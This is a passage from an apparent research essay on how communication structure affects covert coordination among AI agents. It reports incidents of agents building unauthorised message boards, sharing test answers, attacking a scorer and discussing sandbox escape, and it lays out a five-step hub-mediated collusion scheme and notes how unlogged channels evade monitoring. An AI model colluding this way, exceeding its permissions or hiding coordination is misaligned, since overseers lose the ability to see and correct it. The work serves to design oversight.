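Many ordinary participants stopped at the same time as the coordinators, and their absence alone would have reduced activity. The attack had also failed to produce the information about the scorer that most agents wanted, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. The incident therefore doesn't show that an overseer can stop such a group by removing its coordinators. Nobody outside OpenAI has explained why the runs ended, though Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed them.

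Coordinators also seem to have been replaceable. The first coordinator sent about 20% of assignments on July 9 but only about 5% by July 11, when board traffic peaked, because other agents had taken over much of the organising. On July 13, after the eleven had gone, another agent became an important coordinator and helped direct a renewed effort against OpenAI's own software service. It sent 90 of the 429 signed messages that day, more than any other agent.

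When a coordinator was lost, the other agents could still read its old messages and write new ones, so the communication graph stayed almost unchanged. In a star network, by contrast, losing the hub disconnects all the other agents. To measure how much coordinators matter, a researcher would have to stop only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others.

OpenAI had already removed one board by accident on July 6, when it replaced the internal service after an outage and erased the messages agents had been leaving there. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 the agents had created two new boards. The busier one was created about five hours after the other. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier board existed. Anything the model had learned from using that board would have remained after the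 messages were erased.

### OpenAI's explanation and changes

According to OpenAI, the first such message appeared on May 12, when an agent in training asked whether any other agent had a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to answer them. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an improvised board that agents in an ExploitGym run were using, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. During the investigation of the July outage, incident leaders did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI did not shut down the places where agents exchanged messages until July 20, after another alert.

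OpenAI could therefore have seen parts of the actual graph for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI thinks the behaviour grew out of training that rewards collaboration, in which models learn to divide up work using an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool improvised a channel, and training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI's explanation of the behaviour is plausible, but it comes from the company that trained the model, and Wijk and colleagues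 did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

OpenAI has since removed the shared software service from the environment where its research agents run. It is also extending its use of monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. New rules for escalating incidents will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and OpenAI plans to train models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels.

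The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate after learning what to look for, and the monitor has not yet been tested against a group of agents that tries to avoid it.

### A volunteer wiki and public code repositories

Another board, this one on the open internet, came to light in September 2026. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen of the Nightingale collective described it in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Agents had been posting on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 different names. The agents shared test answers, among other things.

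That is about five messages per name, compared with nearly 60 per agent on the July board. The wiki's users may have been less involved, or each may have used several names. The wiki's researchers had only the posts and could not match names to transcripts, as the July investigators could. A public page also doesn't record which agents read it without writing, so the graph is missing the edges into silent readers.

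The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI is strong but indirect. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. The agents' task is less certain. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes a test of web research, while Ars Technica describes a likely test of hacking ability.

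Within days, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported sites besides the wiki where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions, including posting messages and sharing data with one another. Volunteers were still finding new sites when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) a day later.

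The UK government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Instances of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson calls this case less egregious than OpenAI's, and gives no figures for how many agents took part or how much they gained. The case still makes it less likely that the behaviour is specific to OpenAI's training.

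In all these incidents, agents communicated through a common store rather than a ring or chain of private channels. When the intended graph has no edges, a place that every agent can already reach may be the only channel available, so the incidents don't show that agents prefer boards.

A store also connects agents that never run at the same time. The founder of the July board left notes that remained after its run ended, and a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted its signature system. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found and used material that earlier agents had left on the internal service. An overseer who looked only for messages between concurrent agents would have missed these edges.

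## Laboratory studies of human groups with restricted communication

Psychologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began testing how communication graphs affect small groups of people in the late 1940s. The participants in these and most later experiments had no secret to keep, so the results are better evidence about leadership, errors and agreement than about collusion.

### Five people passing notes

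Alex Bavelas devised the method and described it in *Communication Patterns in Task-Oriented Groups* (1950). The best-known version is Leavitt's thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (1949), which led to a journal article in 1951. Five students sat around a table, separated by partitions, and passed notes through slots. By blocking some of the slots, Leavitt could set up any graph. Leavitt compared a ring (Leavitt's "circle"), a chain, a star (the "wheel") and a "Y", in which the central member has three neighbours and one of them connects to the fifth member.

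Each student had a card with five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and every member had to identify it. Five groups worked in each graph, and each group solved 15 problems.

| Average per group, unless stated | Ring | Chain | Y | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
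| Errors over 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors over 15 trials, median group | 14 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Students (of 25) naming the most popular choice of leader | 6 | 12 | 17 | 23 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0 to 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

A group of five needs at least eight messages to solve the problem, because it takes four to collect the information in one place and four to send out the answer. Every star group solved it in eight at least once. The evidence on speed is weaker. Times varied so much within each graph that Leavitt felt the experiment had not really tested speed, and only the groups' fastest trials differed significantly between graphs.

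In theory, the ring should have been the fastest. If each member writes one note at a time, a ring can finish in three steps, because several pairs of neighbours can swap information at once. A star needs five steps, one for the outer members to write to the hub and four for the hub to answer them one by one. But the ring groups never settled on a procedure, and most of their members kept sending messages until they received the answer or could work it out.

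Slow handwriting limits a human hub, but software can send one answer to every outer agent at once, so a star of LLM agents needs two steps regardless of its size. A ring of nine agents needs four steps, even if every agent forwards everything it knows to both neighbours.

The hub's leadership seems more likely to transfer to LLM teams. Nobody told the hub to lead, but 23 of the 25 students in the star networks named it as the leader because all the information arrived there. *Network brokerage and the perception of leadership* (Burt, Reagans and Volvovsky) describes a modern version of the experiment, which confirmed that people seem like leaders when they coordinate information between others who are not connected. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, naming a CEO in the prompt while leaving every channel open made little difference.

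Enjoyment also depended on position. People at the hub rated their job 97 out of 100 on average, while the averages for the four outer positions ranged from 20 to 42.5. When Leavitt tried the chain on a group of graduate students, the two at the ends pulled down the partitions and talked aloud despite strict orders not to. Boredom and resentment of low status probably do not affect LLM agents this way, but they can have other motives for adding edges to the intended graph. Most of the OpenAI agents that found the July message board seem to have been looking for help with tasks they could not solve.

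### Errors and shortcuts

The ring groups made the most errors, but they corrected 61% of them, compared with 37% in the chain. They also sent 24 messages pointing out an impossible answer, while the star groups sent five. Leavitt suggests that people who depend on one neighbour accept whatever answer they get, whereas people with two sources can compare them.

The star fits this explanation less well. Leavitt writes that the ring corrected a larger share of its errors than any other graph, but the averages in the thesis imply that the star corrected 78% of its errors. One unusual group distorts the star's figures. Its hub mistook the notes it received for answers and passed them on as answers, and this was probably the group that made 34 of the 49 errors in the five stars. This group is an early example of an error cascade that starts at the hub. Leavitt also notes that one misreading by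 a hub can produce several recorded errors, because the others sensibly trust the answer they are sent.

Some students realized that they could send only the symbol missing from their card instead of listing the five on it. Two of the ring groups found this shortcut, and all five members of each adopted it. In four of the star groups at least one member used it, but it became universal in only one of them. One student in a star group who suggested the shortcut was ordered not to use it. These numbers are very small, but they raise the possibility that a hub can block a new habit. That would be useful to an overseer if the habit were skipping checks, but harmful if it were a better way to work.

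### Does the graph matter once a group is organised?

Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, separated two effects that Leavitt's experiment had combined. A graph may affect how easily a group organises itself and how well it works once organised. They compared the star, the ring and the complete graph on the same kind of simple task. The star groups were fastest overall and the ring groups slowest, but the differences were not significant among groups that had reached a stable organisation.

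Members of a star have little to decide, because the outer members can write only to the hub. In a complete graph, the group has to choose someone to collect the information and then ignore most of its channels, after which it works like a star.

The psychologist Marvin Shaw objected that Guetzkow and Simon had shown only a correlation, since groups that organised themselves well may have been more capable to begin with. Longer experiments give Guetzkow and Simon's view some support. Burgess (1968), in *Communication Networks: An Experimental Reevaluation*, had groups of four solve 800 problems each, with rewards and penalties. Stars took about 200 to 300 problems to reach a steady speed and rings took 500 to 600, but their final speeds were similar. Most earlier experiments had stopped after 60 problems or fewer, so they may mainly have measured how quickly groups learn.

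People also carry habits from one graph to another. *Changing Small-Group Communication Networks* (1962) reports that groups that had worked in different graphs later performed differently in identical ones. An LLM agent that starts with an empty context has no memory of earlier graphs, although it may have habits from training. Its developer can also describe an efficient procedure in the prompt, so a team of agents might skip most of the learning that accounted for the difference between rings and stars.

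The main lesson for an overseer is that a team connected as a complete graph may communicate as a star in practice. If nine auditors can all write to one another but eight send everything to the ninth, that auditor has much of a hub's influence, though the others can still write to one another directly.

### Harder problems

Shaw's (1964) review, *Communication Networks*, found that centralised groups did better on simple tasks, such as finding a common symbol, and decentralised groups did better on complex ones, as summarised in *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023). In a typical complex task, members had to work out how many trucks a company needed to move its furniture, with the necessary numbers divided among them. Shaw argued that complex tasks overload the person at the hub, who has to handle everyone's messages and do the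 arithmetic as well.

The reversal is less consistent than this summary suggests. Burgess's list of the early experiments includes ten comparisons on complex tasks. The complete graph was fastest in six, the star in one, and the other three showed no significant difference. Four of the six that favoured the complete graph came from Shaw and co-authors.

More recent experiments suggest that tasks described as "complex" differ in what they demand. Reagans and colleagues asked 77 teams to identify a shared symbol in each of 15 trials, using abstract figures called tangrams that have no obvious names. If a team called one figure "bunny", members could confuse it with two others that also looked like rabbits. Centralised teams took longer to develop a shared vocabulary, but having one improved their accuracy more than it improved that of decentralised teams. Reagans and colleagues argue that members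 who cannot copy one another try out more names, so the team has better ones to choose from. Teams whose graphs combined centralised and decentralised features did best.

*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports a similar advantage in an experiment with 1,620 people and seven graphs. Participants had to solve a murder mystery in which the early clues pointed to the wrong answer. In centralised graphs, people still learned from one another, but those on the periphery were more independent and less likely to stay with the mistaken consensus. This supports using sparse connections when a group risks agreeing too soon. Sparse connections would not help if the person at the hub held the false belief and everyone trusted them.

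LLM agents read much faster than people, so a hub can handle far more messages before it becomes a bottleneck, though it can still lose details when it summarises those messages. Kim and colleagues' experiments partially test Shaw's finding because they gave LLM teams demanding tasks. Teams arranged as stars and as complete graphs had almost the same average success rate, so the decentralised teams had no clear advantage.

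### Adoption in clustered networks

Complex contagion theory predicts that behaviour people adopt only after exposure to several sources spreads better through clustered graphs. Centola (2010) tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, with 1,528 members of an online health community. Each member had a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies" and received an email whenever one of them joined a health forum. Some networks were clustered, so a member's buddies were often each other's buddies. The other networks had random links but the same number of buddies per member.

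On average, 53.8% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38.3% in the random ones. The behaviour spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks, and people were more likely to join after a second email than after one.

The random networks still reached more than a third of their members, so many people evidently needed only one source. Agreeing to approve invoices unread is riskier than joining a free forum, so it might require more reinforcement. Part of the effect may also arise because people overlook emails and a second one reminds them. An LLM agent receives every message in its context and should need fewer reminders, though it may still find a proposal more convincing when two colleagues make it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could send some agents two messages from one colleague and others one message from each of two colleagues.

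### A well-connected minority

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) studied whether people with conflicting incentives could agree. Thirty-six people each chose red or blue and could change their choice at any time, but saw only their network neighbours' choices. If all 36 chose the same colour within a minute, everyone earned money, some more for red and others more for blue. Otherwise, nobody earned anything.

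In 27 of the games, a small group of the best-connected people preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. The players agreed in 24 of these games, always on the minority's colour.

A star network of nine people shows how this can happen. Suppose the hub prefers red and all eight outer members prefer blue. Each outer member sees only the hub's choice, red, and cannot know that the other seven also prefer blue. If agreement matters more to them than colour, it is sensible for them to choose red. An overseer therefore cannot infer from a unanimous decision that most members preferred it.

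Simulations by Passaro and colleagues found a close parallel in LLM populations, where a committed minority needed far fewer agents to overturn a convention if it held the best-connected positions. The advantage of being well connected therefore doesn't seem to depend on human status. The committed agents never changed their word, though, whereas people in the human minority could give in and still earn something. The one-minute limit in the human experiment may also have mattered, because it gave people a reason to settle quickly.

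### Cooperation on fixed graphs

Experiments on defection have produced seemingly conflicting results. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 people play with their neighbours, 625 on a lattice and 604 on an uneven graph with hubs. Cooperation fell to similar levels on both, and was no higher than in groups without a fixed structure. Suri and Watts (2011) also found that graph structure had little effect in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, where they compared graphs ranging from separate cliques to random networks. People gave more when their neighbours did, but this influence did not spread past direct neighbours.

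Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) did find an effect, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They arranged people in rings with two, four or six neighbours each and varied the benefit of cooperating relative to its cost. Cooperation remained stable when this ratio exceeded the number of neighbours, as the rule from evolutionary biology predicts. It declined when the ratio was lower, or when the experimenters kept reshuffling the neighbours.

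The payoffs probably explain much of the disagreement. In the experiment with 1,229 people, cooperating with a cooperative neighbour cost a player 3 points and gave the neighbour 7, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2.3. This is well below the number of neighbours each player had on the lattice, which was four. The rule that compares these two numbers assumes a constant cost, but cooperating with a defector cost nothing in that game, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a null result at a low ratio does not contradict a positive result where the ratio is high.

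The rule's success does not show that people copy successful neighbours, which is the process behind the rule. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people responded to what their neighbours had done and ignored how much they had earned. The rule may instead work because people with few neighbours can reward cooperation more easily, since each player makes a single choice that applies to every neighbour. With six neighbours, a player who stops cooperating to punish one defector also punishes the other five.

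Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues directly tested whether the null result transfers to LLM agents, using the same numbers of players and the same payoffs as the experiment with 1,229 people. Their Llama 4 agents cooperated at similar rates on the lattice and the uneven graph, so the shape again made little difference. However, the paper's title describes this as collective cooperation "without individual fidelity", meaning that similar totals came from agents that did not behave like individual people. Cooperation also varied between models, so a developer could not use the human figure to predict how a new model would behave. The test also does not show whether LLM agents would cooperate more under the conditions that worked for Rand and colleagues, because the ratio of benefit to cost was again too low.

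## Records of human conspiracies

Price-fixers and smugglers have something to hide, unlike the people in the laboratory networks. Court files, wiretaps and seized emails sometimes record who talked to whom.

### Three price-fixing conspiracies

In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly agreed on prices and shared out contracts. According to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*, a judge sent seven executives to jail in February 1961, gave 23 others suspended sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million.

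Baker and Faulkner (1993), in *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*, reconstructed the communication graphs of three of these conspiracies, in switchgear, transformers and steam turbines. They worked mainly from sworn testimony to a US Senate committee, and linked two people if, according to the testimony, they had been in direct contact about the scheme.

Switchgear and transformers involved fairly routine decisions. For sealed bids on switchgear, the conspirators could follow a rotating schedule, the "phases of the moon", that set whose turn it was to bid lowest. This was harder to do with turbines. The court in *Ohio Valley Electric Corp. v. General Electric Co.* (1965) noted that turbines varied in capacity, fuel and number of shafts, generally took two to three years to build, and had complicated prices that required special price books.

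Shaw's experiments suggest that groups should decentralise for complex work and centralise for simple work. The conspirators did the opposite, according to openscienceASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*. The turbine conspiracy was the most centralised, while the other two had a looser two-tier structure, with a buffer between senior and junior members. Baker and Faulkner argue that illegal networks put concealment before efficiency, but that the information they have to process limits how well they can hide. Executives can leave a rotating schedule to their subordinates, but they have to attend meetings about complicated bids themselves because those bids need judgement and authority.

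Four characteristics significantly raised a participant's chance of a guilty verdict. In descending order of effect, they were

- having many direct contacts in the conspiracy,
- taking part in a decentralised conspiracy,
- being a top executive in the centralised turbine conspiracy, and
- being a middle manager.

Centralisation therefore seems to have protected most participants in the turbine conspiracy, but not the executives who ran it.

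The effect of direct contacts is partly circular, because the same testimony supplies both the edges in the graph and the evidence for the prosecution. If five witnesses describe meeting the same manager, their testimony gives that manager five edges and also helps the prosecutor's case. Someone with just as many contacts whom nobody named would look both peripheral and innocent.

In the review *Covert networks*, Oliver (2014) reports densities of 23.3%, 32.4% and 35.5% for the three graphs. Baker and Faulkner took these figures as evidence against the idea that covert networks are sparse. But density depends heavily on group size. A group of nine needs a density of at least 22% to be connected, while a group of 30 can be connected at just under 7%. In a group of 30, a density of 23.3% would give each person an average of about seven contacts. Oliver also describes all three graphs as centralised,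 so the differences between them were probably a matter of degree.

Three conspiracies in one industry cannot establish that complex schemes need a centre. The explanation also depends on some members having more authority than others. Copies of one model have the same judgement, so they would need a central agent for a complex scheme only if that agent had access or permissions the others lacked.

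### Corrupt and legitimate projects at Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Unlike the electrical testimony, its emails also cover legitimate work, which allowed Aven (2015), in *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks*, to compare how communication developed in corrupt and legitimate projects.

In an early version of the analysis, which Aven presented at a workshop, the corrupt projects used a sparse hub-and-spoke network instead of a densely connected web. Science News reported that employees who worked on both legitimate and corrupt projects passed on information very differently on the corrupt ones. This strengthens the comparison, because personality differences between honest and dishonest employees cannot explain why the same people changed their behaviour.

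At the outset, the corrupt projects did not differ from the legitimate ones in transitivity, which is the tendency for Ann to write to Carol if Ann writes to Bob and Bob writes to Carol. This measure would therefore have given an overseer no early warning.

The corrupt projects were also all smaller than the legitimate ones. The largest corrupt project had 171 members and the smallest legitimate one had 264, according to an *Erratum* (2018). *Erratum* still calls these sizes comparable, although the second is 54% larger. Size probably does not explain why the corrupt networks were sparse. If everyone emailed ten colleagues, a project of 171 people would have a density of 5.9% and one of 264 would have 3.8%, so the smaller project should look denser. But a smaller project may be easier to run through one person, which could explain some of the hub-and-spoke pattern.

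Emails also leave out conversations in person and by phone. Employees who knew that a project was illegal had good reason to avoid writing about it, so the email graph could be sparse even if many of them were talking to each other. Logs of LLM agents' messages may be incomplete in the same way if the agents move from a logged channel to an unlogged one. An unexpected drop in logged messages therefore does not necessarily mean that agents have stopped coordinating.

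### Smugglers and hijackers

Lindelauf and colleagues model covert networks as a compromise between efficiency and secrecy. Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007), in *The efficiency/security trade-off in criminal networks*, argue that the best compromise depends on how soon and how often a group has to act, which they call its "time-to-task". Drug importers need a steady income, so they must keep arranging shipments and payments. A terrorist group may plan a single attack for years, so its members can communicate slowly.

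Morselli and colleagues compared a Montreal drug-importing network with the network of the September 11 hijackers. The drug network was more centralised and had a core of closely connected members, which the hijackers' network lacked. Oliver points out that this comparison rests on one case of each type.

Krebs (2002) used news reports to map the network of the 19 September 11 hijackers and found 27 ties of prior trust, only nine more than the minimum needed to connect them all. The average distance between two hijackers was 4.75 steps. Meetings to coordinate the plot added six temporary ties, which reduced the average to 2.79. A covert group can therefore stay sparsely connected until it needs to act, then add a few ties.

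DAIS's *Dynamic Patterns of Terrorist Networks* reports a similar change in data on 11 attacks. The networks became more connected as the year of the attack approached and much less connected afterwards, when law enforcement disrupted them. Part of the recorded increase may be due to closer investigation, since investigators usually look hardest at the period just before an attack.

If time-to-task were the main influence, cartels should resemble drug importers, because they also need a steady income. The evidence is mixed. Fourteen cartels that the Dutch competition authority fined between 2007 and 2012 mostly communicated often and through some central person or list. One of them abbreviated its customers' names for secrecy, but two ambiguous codes led to 12 faxes of questions and answers, which created more evidence.

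The makers of graphite electrodes, which steelworks use to melt scrap, ran a decentralised, low-density cartel. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, reconstructed it from European Commission records of who attended which meetings. The cartel raised prices by about 45% on average between roughly 1992 and 1998. Its instigators seem to have coordinated the others from positions that hid them from investigators, much like the hidden leaders in Waniek and colleagues' model.

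How a covert network recruits may also affect its shape. Oliver cites a comparison by the sociologist Bonnie Erickson, in which groups that controlled recruitment centrally developed centralised networks and groups that didn't did not. Oliver also warns against treating these graphs as designs, since there is little evidence that members can see the whole network, let alone plan it. The agents on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board did not plan their graph either.

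### Collusion through a hub

In a hub-and-spoke cartel, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a shared supplier or customer (the hub). Lawyers call an agreement among the spokes the "rim", and it can exist even if no two spokes ever communicate directly.

Suppose the hub of the nine-auditor star wants everyone to approve invoices unread, and each outer auditor will do so only if the others do. The hub can arrange this in five steps:

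1. It asks each outer auditor whether it would stop reading invoices if the other seven did.
2. Each outer auditor agrees on that condition.
3. The hub tells each of them that the other seven have agreed.
4. All eight stop reading, because each expects the rest to do the same.
5. If one of them starts checking invoices again, the hub notices and warns the others or gives that auditor harder batches.

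The first three steps take 24 messages, all sent over the star's eight official channels. No outer auditor needs a private channel to another.

Under the theory of complex contagion, an outer auditor could never join a pact that required two sources. But a hub that reports seven promises can provide the missing reassurance, if the auditor believes the hub. The hub could even invent the promises, and the outer auditors would have no independent way to check.

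Harrington (2018), in *How Do Hub-and-Spoke Cartels Operate?*, used nine cases to study how such cartels reach a common understanding and enforce it. One puzzle is why a supplier would help retailers raise prices, since higher retail prices usually reduce its own sales. Cornerstone Research's *Analyzing Economic Incentives in Hub and Spoke Conspiracies* (2026) gives two common explanations. Participants may offer a partner at another level of the supply chain a share of the profits, or one side may join to avoid punishment by the other. Cornerstone Research asks the same question about companies that provide software to competing firms.

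A hub agent could gain from a secret deal, as Tirole's supervisor could, but a hub that runs the same model as the outer agents may not need one to coordinate with them. A hub could also relay conditional promises simply because it was instructed to keep everyone informed.

*Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000) shows the mechanism in a real market. Toys "R" Us, then a dominant American toy chain, was losing business to warehouse clubs, which sold toys at lower prices. It pressed the major toy manufacturers to stop selling the clubs the same products that it sold. The manufacturers didn't want to give up the clubs' growing business while their rivals kept supplying the clubs. The chain's executives went back and forth between the manufacturers, assuring each that the others would join. When manufacturers later complained that a rival was breaking the arrangement, the chain passed the complaints on.

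Toys "R" Us argued that it had only made separate arrangements with suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission found that at least seven manufacturers had also reached an agreement with one another, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding. The court relied on evidence that the manufacturers would not have acted alone and that refusing profitable sales made little sense unless the others did the same.

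American courts usually treat price-fixing or a boycott among competitors as illegal in itself, but they normally weigh the harm of an agreement between a supplier and a retailer against any benefits. Similar behaviour alone does not prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a broker arranged fraudulent loans for several unconnected groups of people. The Supreme Court held that these were separate conspiracies, even though the broker was the hub of all of them.

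Judges also disagree about how to treat the hub. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), an appeals court majority held that Apple had organised a price-fixing agreement among e-book publishers, and condemned its role in the same way as theirs. A dissenting judge argued that the court should have weighed the benefits of Apple's conduct because Apple did not compete with the publishers. The publishers had also talked to one another directly, so their communication graph was not a simple star.

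English courts have focused on what the participants intended. In *JJB Sports v. Office of Fair Trading* (2006), the Court of Appeal described a case in which one retailer tells a supplier its future prices and the supplier passes them to a second retailer, which uses them to set its own. These steps prove collusion if the first retailer meant the supplier to pass the information on and the second understood why it had received it. A lower tribunal had suggested that it might be enough if the first retailer could reasonably foresee the disclosure. The Court of Appeal thought this might go too far, since firms often have legitimate reasons to discuss prices with suppliers.

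It is hard to establish what an LLM agent intends, but easier to test whether its behavior depends on other agents. A developer could rerun an outer auditor without the hub's reports about its colleagues. If the auditor went back to reading invoices, the promises the hub relayed were probably sustaining the pact. If it still skipped the invoices, it might have been cutting corners on its own, and removing the hub would not solve the problem.

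### The conspiracies that leave no record

Nearly all this evidence comes from conspiracies that were discovered. *How to Hide a Price-Fixing Conspiracy* argues that hundreds of cartels continue because they hide successfully. It catalogues code names, encrypted messages and fake trade associations from more than fifty conspiracies, but could include only methods that were eventually discovered.

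Differences in detection rates can badly distort how common a shape appears in the records. Suppose there are 100 star-shaped conspiracies and 100 ring-shaped ones, and the police catch 40 of the stars and 10 of the rings. Stars will then make up 80% of recorded conspiracies, although their true share is half. Nobody knows the detection rates, so researchers cannot simply correct for them.

An investigation can also make a group appear to have a structure it lacks. If the police tap one phone in a group of nine people who all call each other, they record only the eight of 36 channels that involve that phone, so the recorded graph is a star. In *Inside Criminal Networks*, Morselli (2009) asks whether central participants are simply central targets of the police, and whether intercepted networks are simply failed ones. The group's boundary is also uncertain, because the network that the police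 identify may not match the criminal group (Berlusconi, 2013).

Testimony adds further errors because witnesses forget meetings, protect friends and have reasons to blame others. In an extreme case, the conspiracy itself may be doubtful. Oliver cites a study that used indictments to map Ergenekon, an alleged Turkish terrorist organisation. The graph's density was 9% overall, 73.5% in the core and about 4% in the periphery. In 2019, a Turkish court acquitted the defendants of the charges concerning Ergenekon because prosecutors had not proved that the organisation existed.

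Records of conspiracies have gaps, so there is little support for claims about which network shape is most common or hides a conspiracy best. Oliver's review finds that studies disagree about whether secrecy makes networks denser or more centralised. Comparisons within one set of records are more reliable, because the same gaps may affect both of the networks being compared. For example, Aven compares the same employees on corrupt and non-corrupt projects, although this comparison would be misleading if they avoided email only on the corrupt ones.

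The Montreal drug network allows another such comparison, because police repeatedly seized its shipments over about two years but held off on arrests, so researchers could follow the same group under increasing pressure. The network became less centralised as the seizures continued. The wiretap data may over-represent the participants who interested the police most, but the result suggests that an overseer's actions can change the graph.

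A single well-documented hub-and-spoke cartel is enough to show that rivals can collude without talking to each other, so the selection problem does not undermine this conclusion either. The known cases cannot show how often rivals collude this way.

Developers can avoid some of these problems with LLM agents by logging honest and dishonest teams in the same way, before anyone suspects collusion. They can also place a known coalition in some teams and measure how often a detector misses it, which nobody can do with historical cartels. However, developers can only plant coalitions they have thought of, and collusion through an unlogged channel would be missing from the record, as undiscovered cartels are.

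## Which structures help an overseer see and stop covert coordination

To break up a secret pact among agents, an overseer has to see their messages, recognise the pact, and stop it without halting honest work. A graph that helps with one of these tasks can hinder another. For example, a star makes messages easy to see but the hub hard to shut down.

### How many agents an overseer must watch

Suppose an overseer can read everything that a watched agent sends or receives, and nothing else. It misses a message only if it watches neither the sender nor the receiver. The watched agents must therefore include at least one end of every edge, a set that mathematicians call a vertex cover. For the nine auditors, the smallest such sets are as follows:

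- In the star, the hub is enough.
- In the hierarchy, the overseer needs both managers, because every channel has a manager at one end.
- In the chain, it needs four auditors, such as the second, fourth, sixth and eighth. Three cannot be enough, because the channels 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 have no auditor in common.
- In the ring, it needs five. Each auditor is on only two of the nine channels, so four auditors cover at most eight.
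- In the complete graph, it needs eight, because any two unwatched auditors would have a private channel.

| Graph (nine agents) | Agents to watch | Channels visible from the best single agent | Pairs still in contact after the worst single failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 28 |
| Hierarchy | 2 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 28 |
| Chain | 4 | 2 of 8 | 12 of 28 |
| Ring | 5 | 2 of 9 | 28 of 28 |
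| Ring with four neighbours each | 6 | 4 of 18 | 28 of 28 |
| Complete graph | 8 | 8 of 36 | 28 of 28 |

The last column shows how many pairs of the remaining eight agents can still reach each other after the team loses its most important connector. A single failure does the most damage to the graphs that are easiest to watch. In the hierarchy, watching the top agent, the obvious choice, reveals only two of the eight channels and none of the messages between managers and workers.

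The differences grow with team size. With 100 agents, an overseer still needs to watch only one in a star, but 50 in a ring or chain and 99 in a complete graph.

These counts assume that each connected pair of agents has its own channel. If all the agents in a complete graph share one open conversation, the overseer needs only one member's log. The code that delivers messages can also log every channel, whatever the graph. Which agents the overseer monitors matters more if the overseer also wants to read their reasoning and tool use, or if the agents belong to different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that each organisation's logs stay within that organisation unless the organisations build something to join them.

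### Six design choices

The table gives a rough comparison of six ways to make covert coordination easier to see or stop.

| Design choice | Helps to see messages | Helps to recognise a pact | Helps to stop it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hub | A lot | A little | A lot, if the hub is honest | One agent can blind the overseer or halt the work |
| Mandatory logged board | A lot | Somewhat | Somewhat | Agents read much that they don't need |
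| Fewer edges | Depends on the shape | No | Somewhat | Honest agents have fewer ways to check claims |
| Cross-checks that bypass managers | No | A lot | No | Duplicate work |
| Separate checks on agents that control resources | No | Somewhat | A lot | Delay |
| Comparing the actual graph with the intended one | Finds unofficial channels | Somewhat | No | Records of every place where agents can write |

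### A trusted hub or a logged board

If the overseer relies on the hub's own record of the messages, a compromised hub can omit anything. To check that record, the overseer would need a second one from the agent at the other end of each channel. Collecting both records for every channel means watching all nine agents in any connected graph, so the star loses its advantage if the overseer doesn't trust the hub.

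Logging messages in the delivery code prevents false records, but it doesn't stop the hub from arranging a pact itself, as Toys "R" Us did among toy manufacturers. A company could also keep a standby hub, preferably running a different model, in case the first fails or the overseer has to shut it down.

A board run by ordinary code also gives the overseer a single place to look, without relying on an agent to relay messages. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a research testbed built around such boards. Agents can read a board and add to it but cannot erase anything, and the testbed logs the transcripts for later analysis. The experimenter chooses which agents belong to each board. A board with two members works like an ordinary edge, so a developer could reproduce any of the graphs above and still have a complete log.

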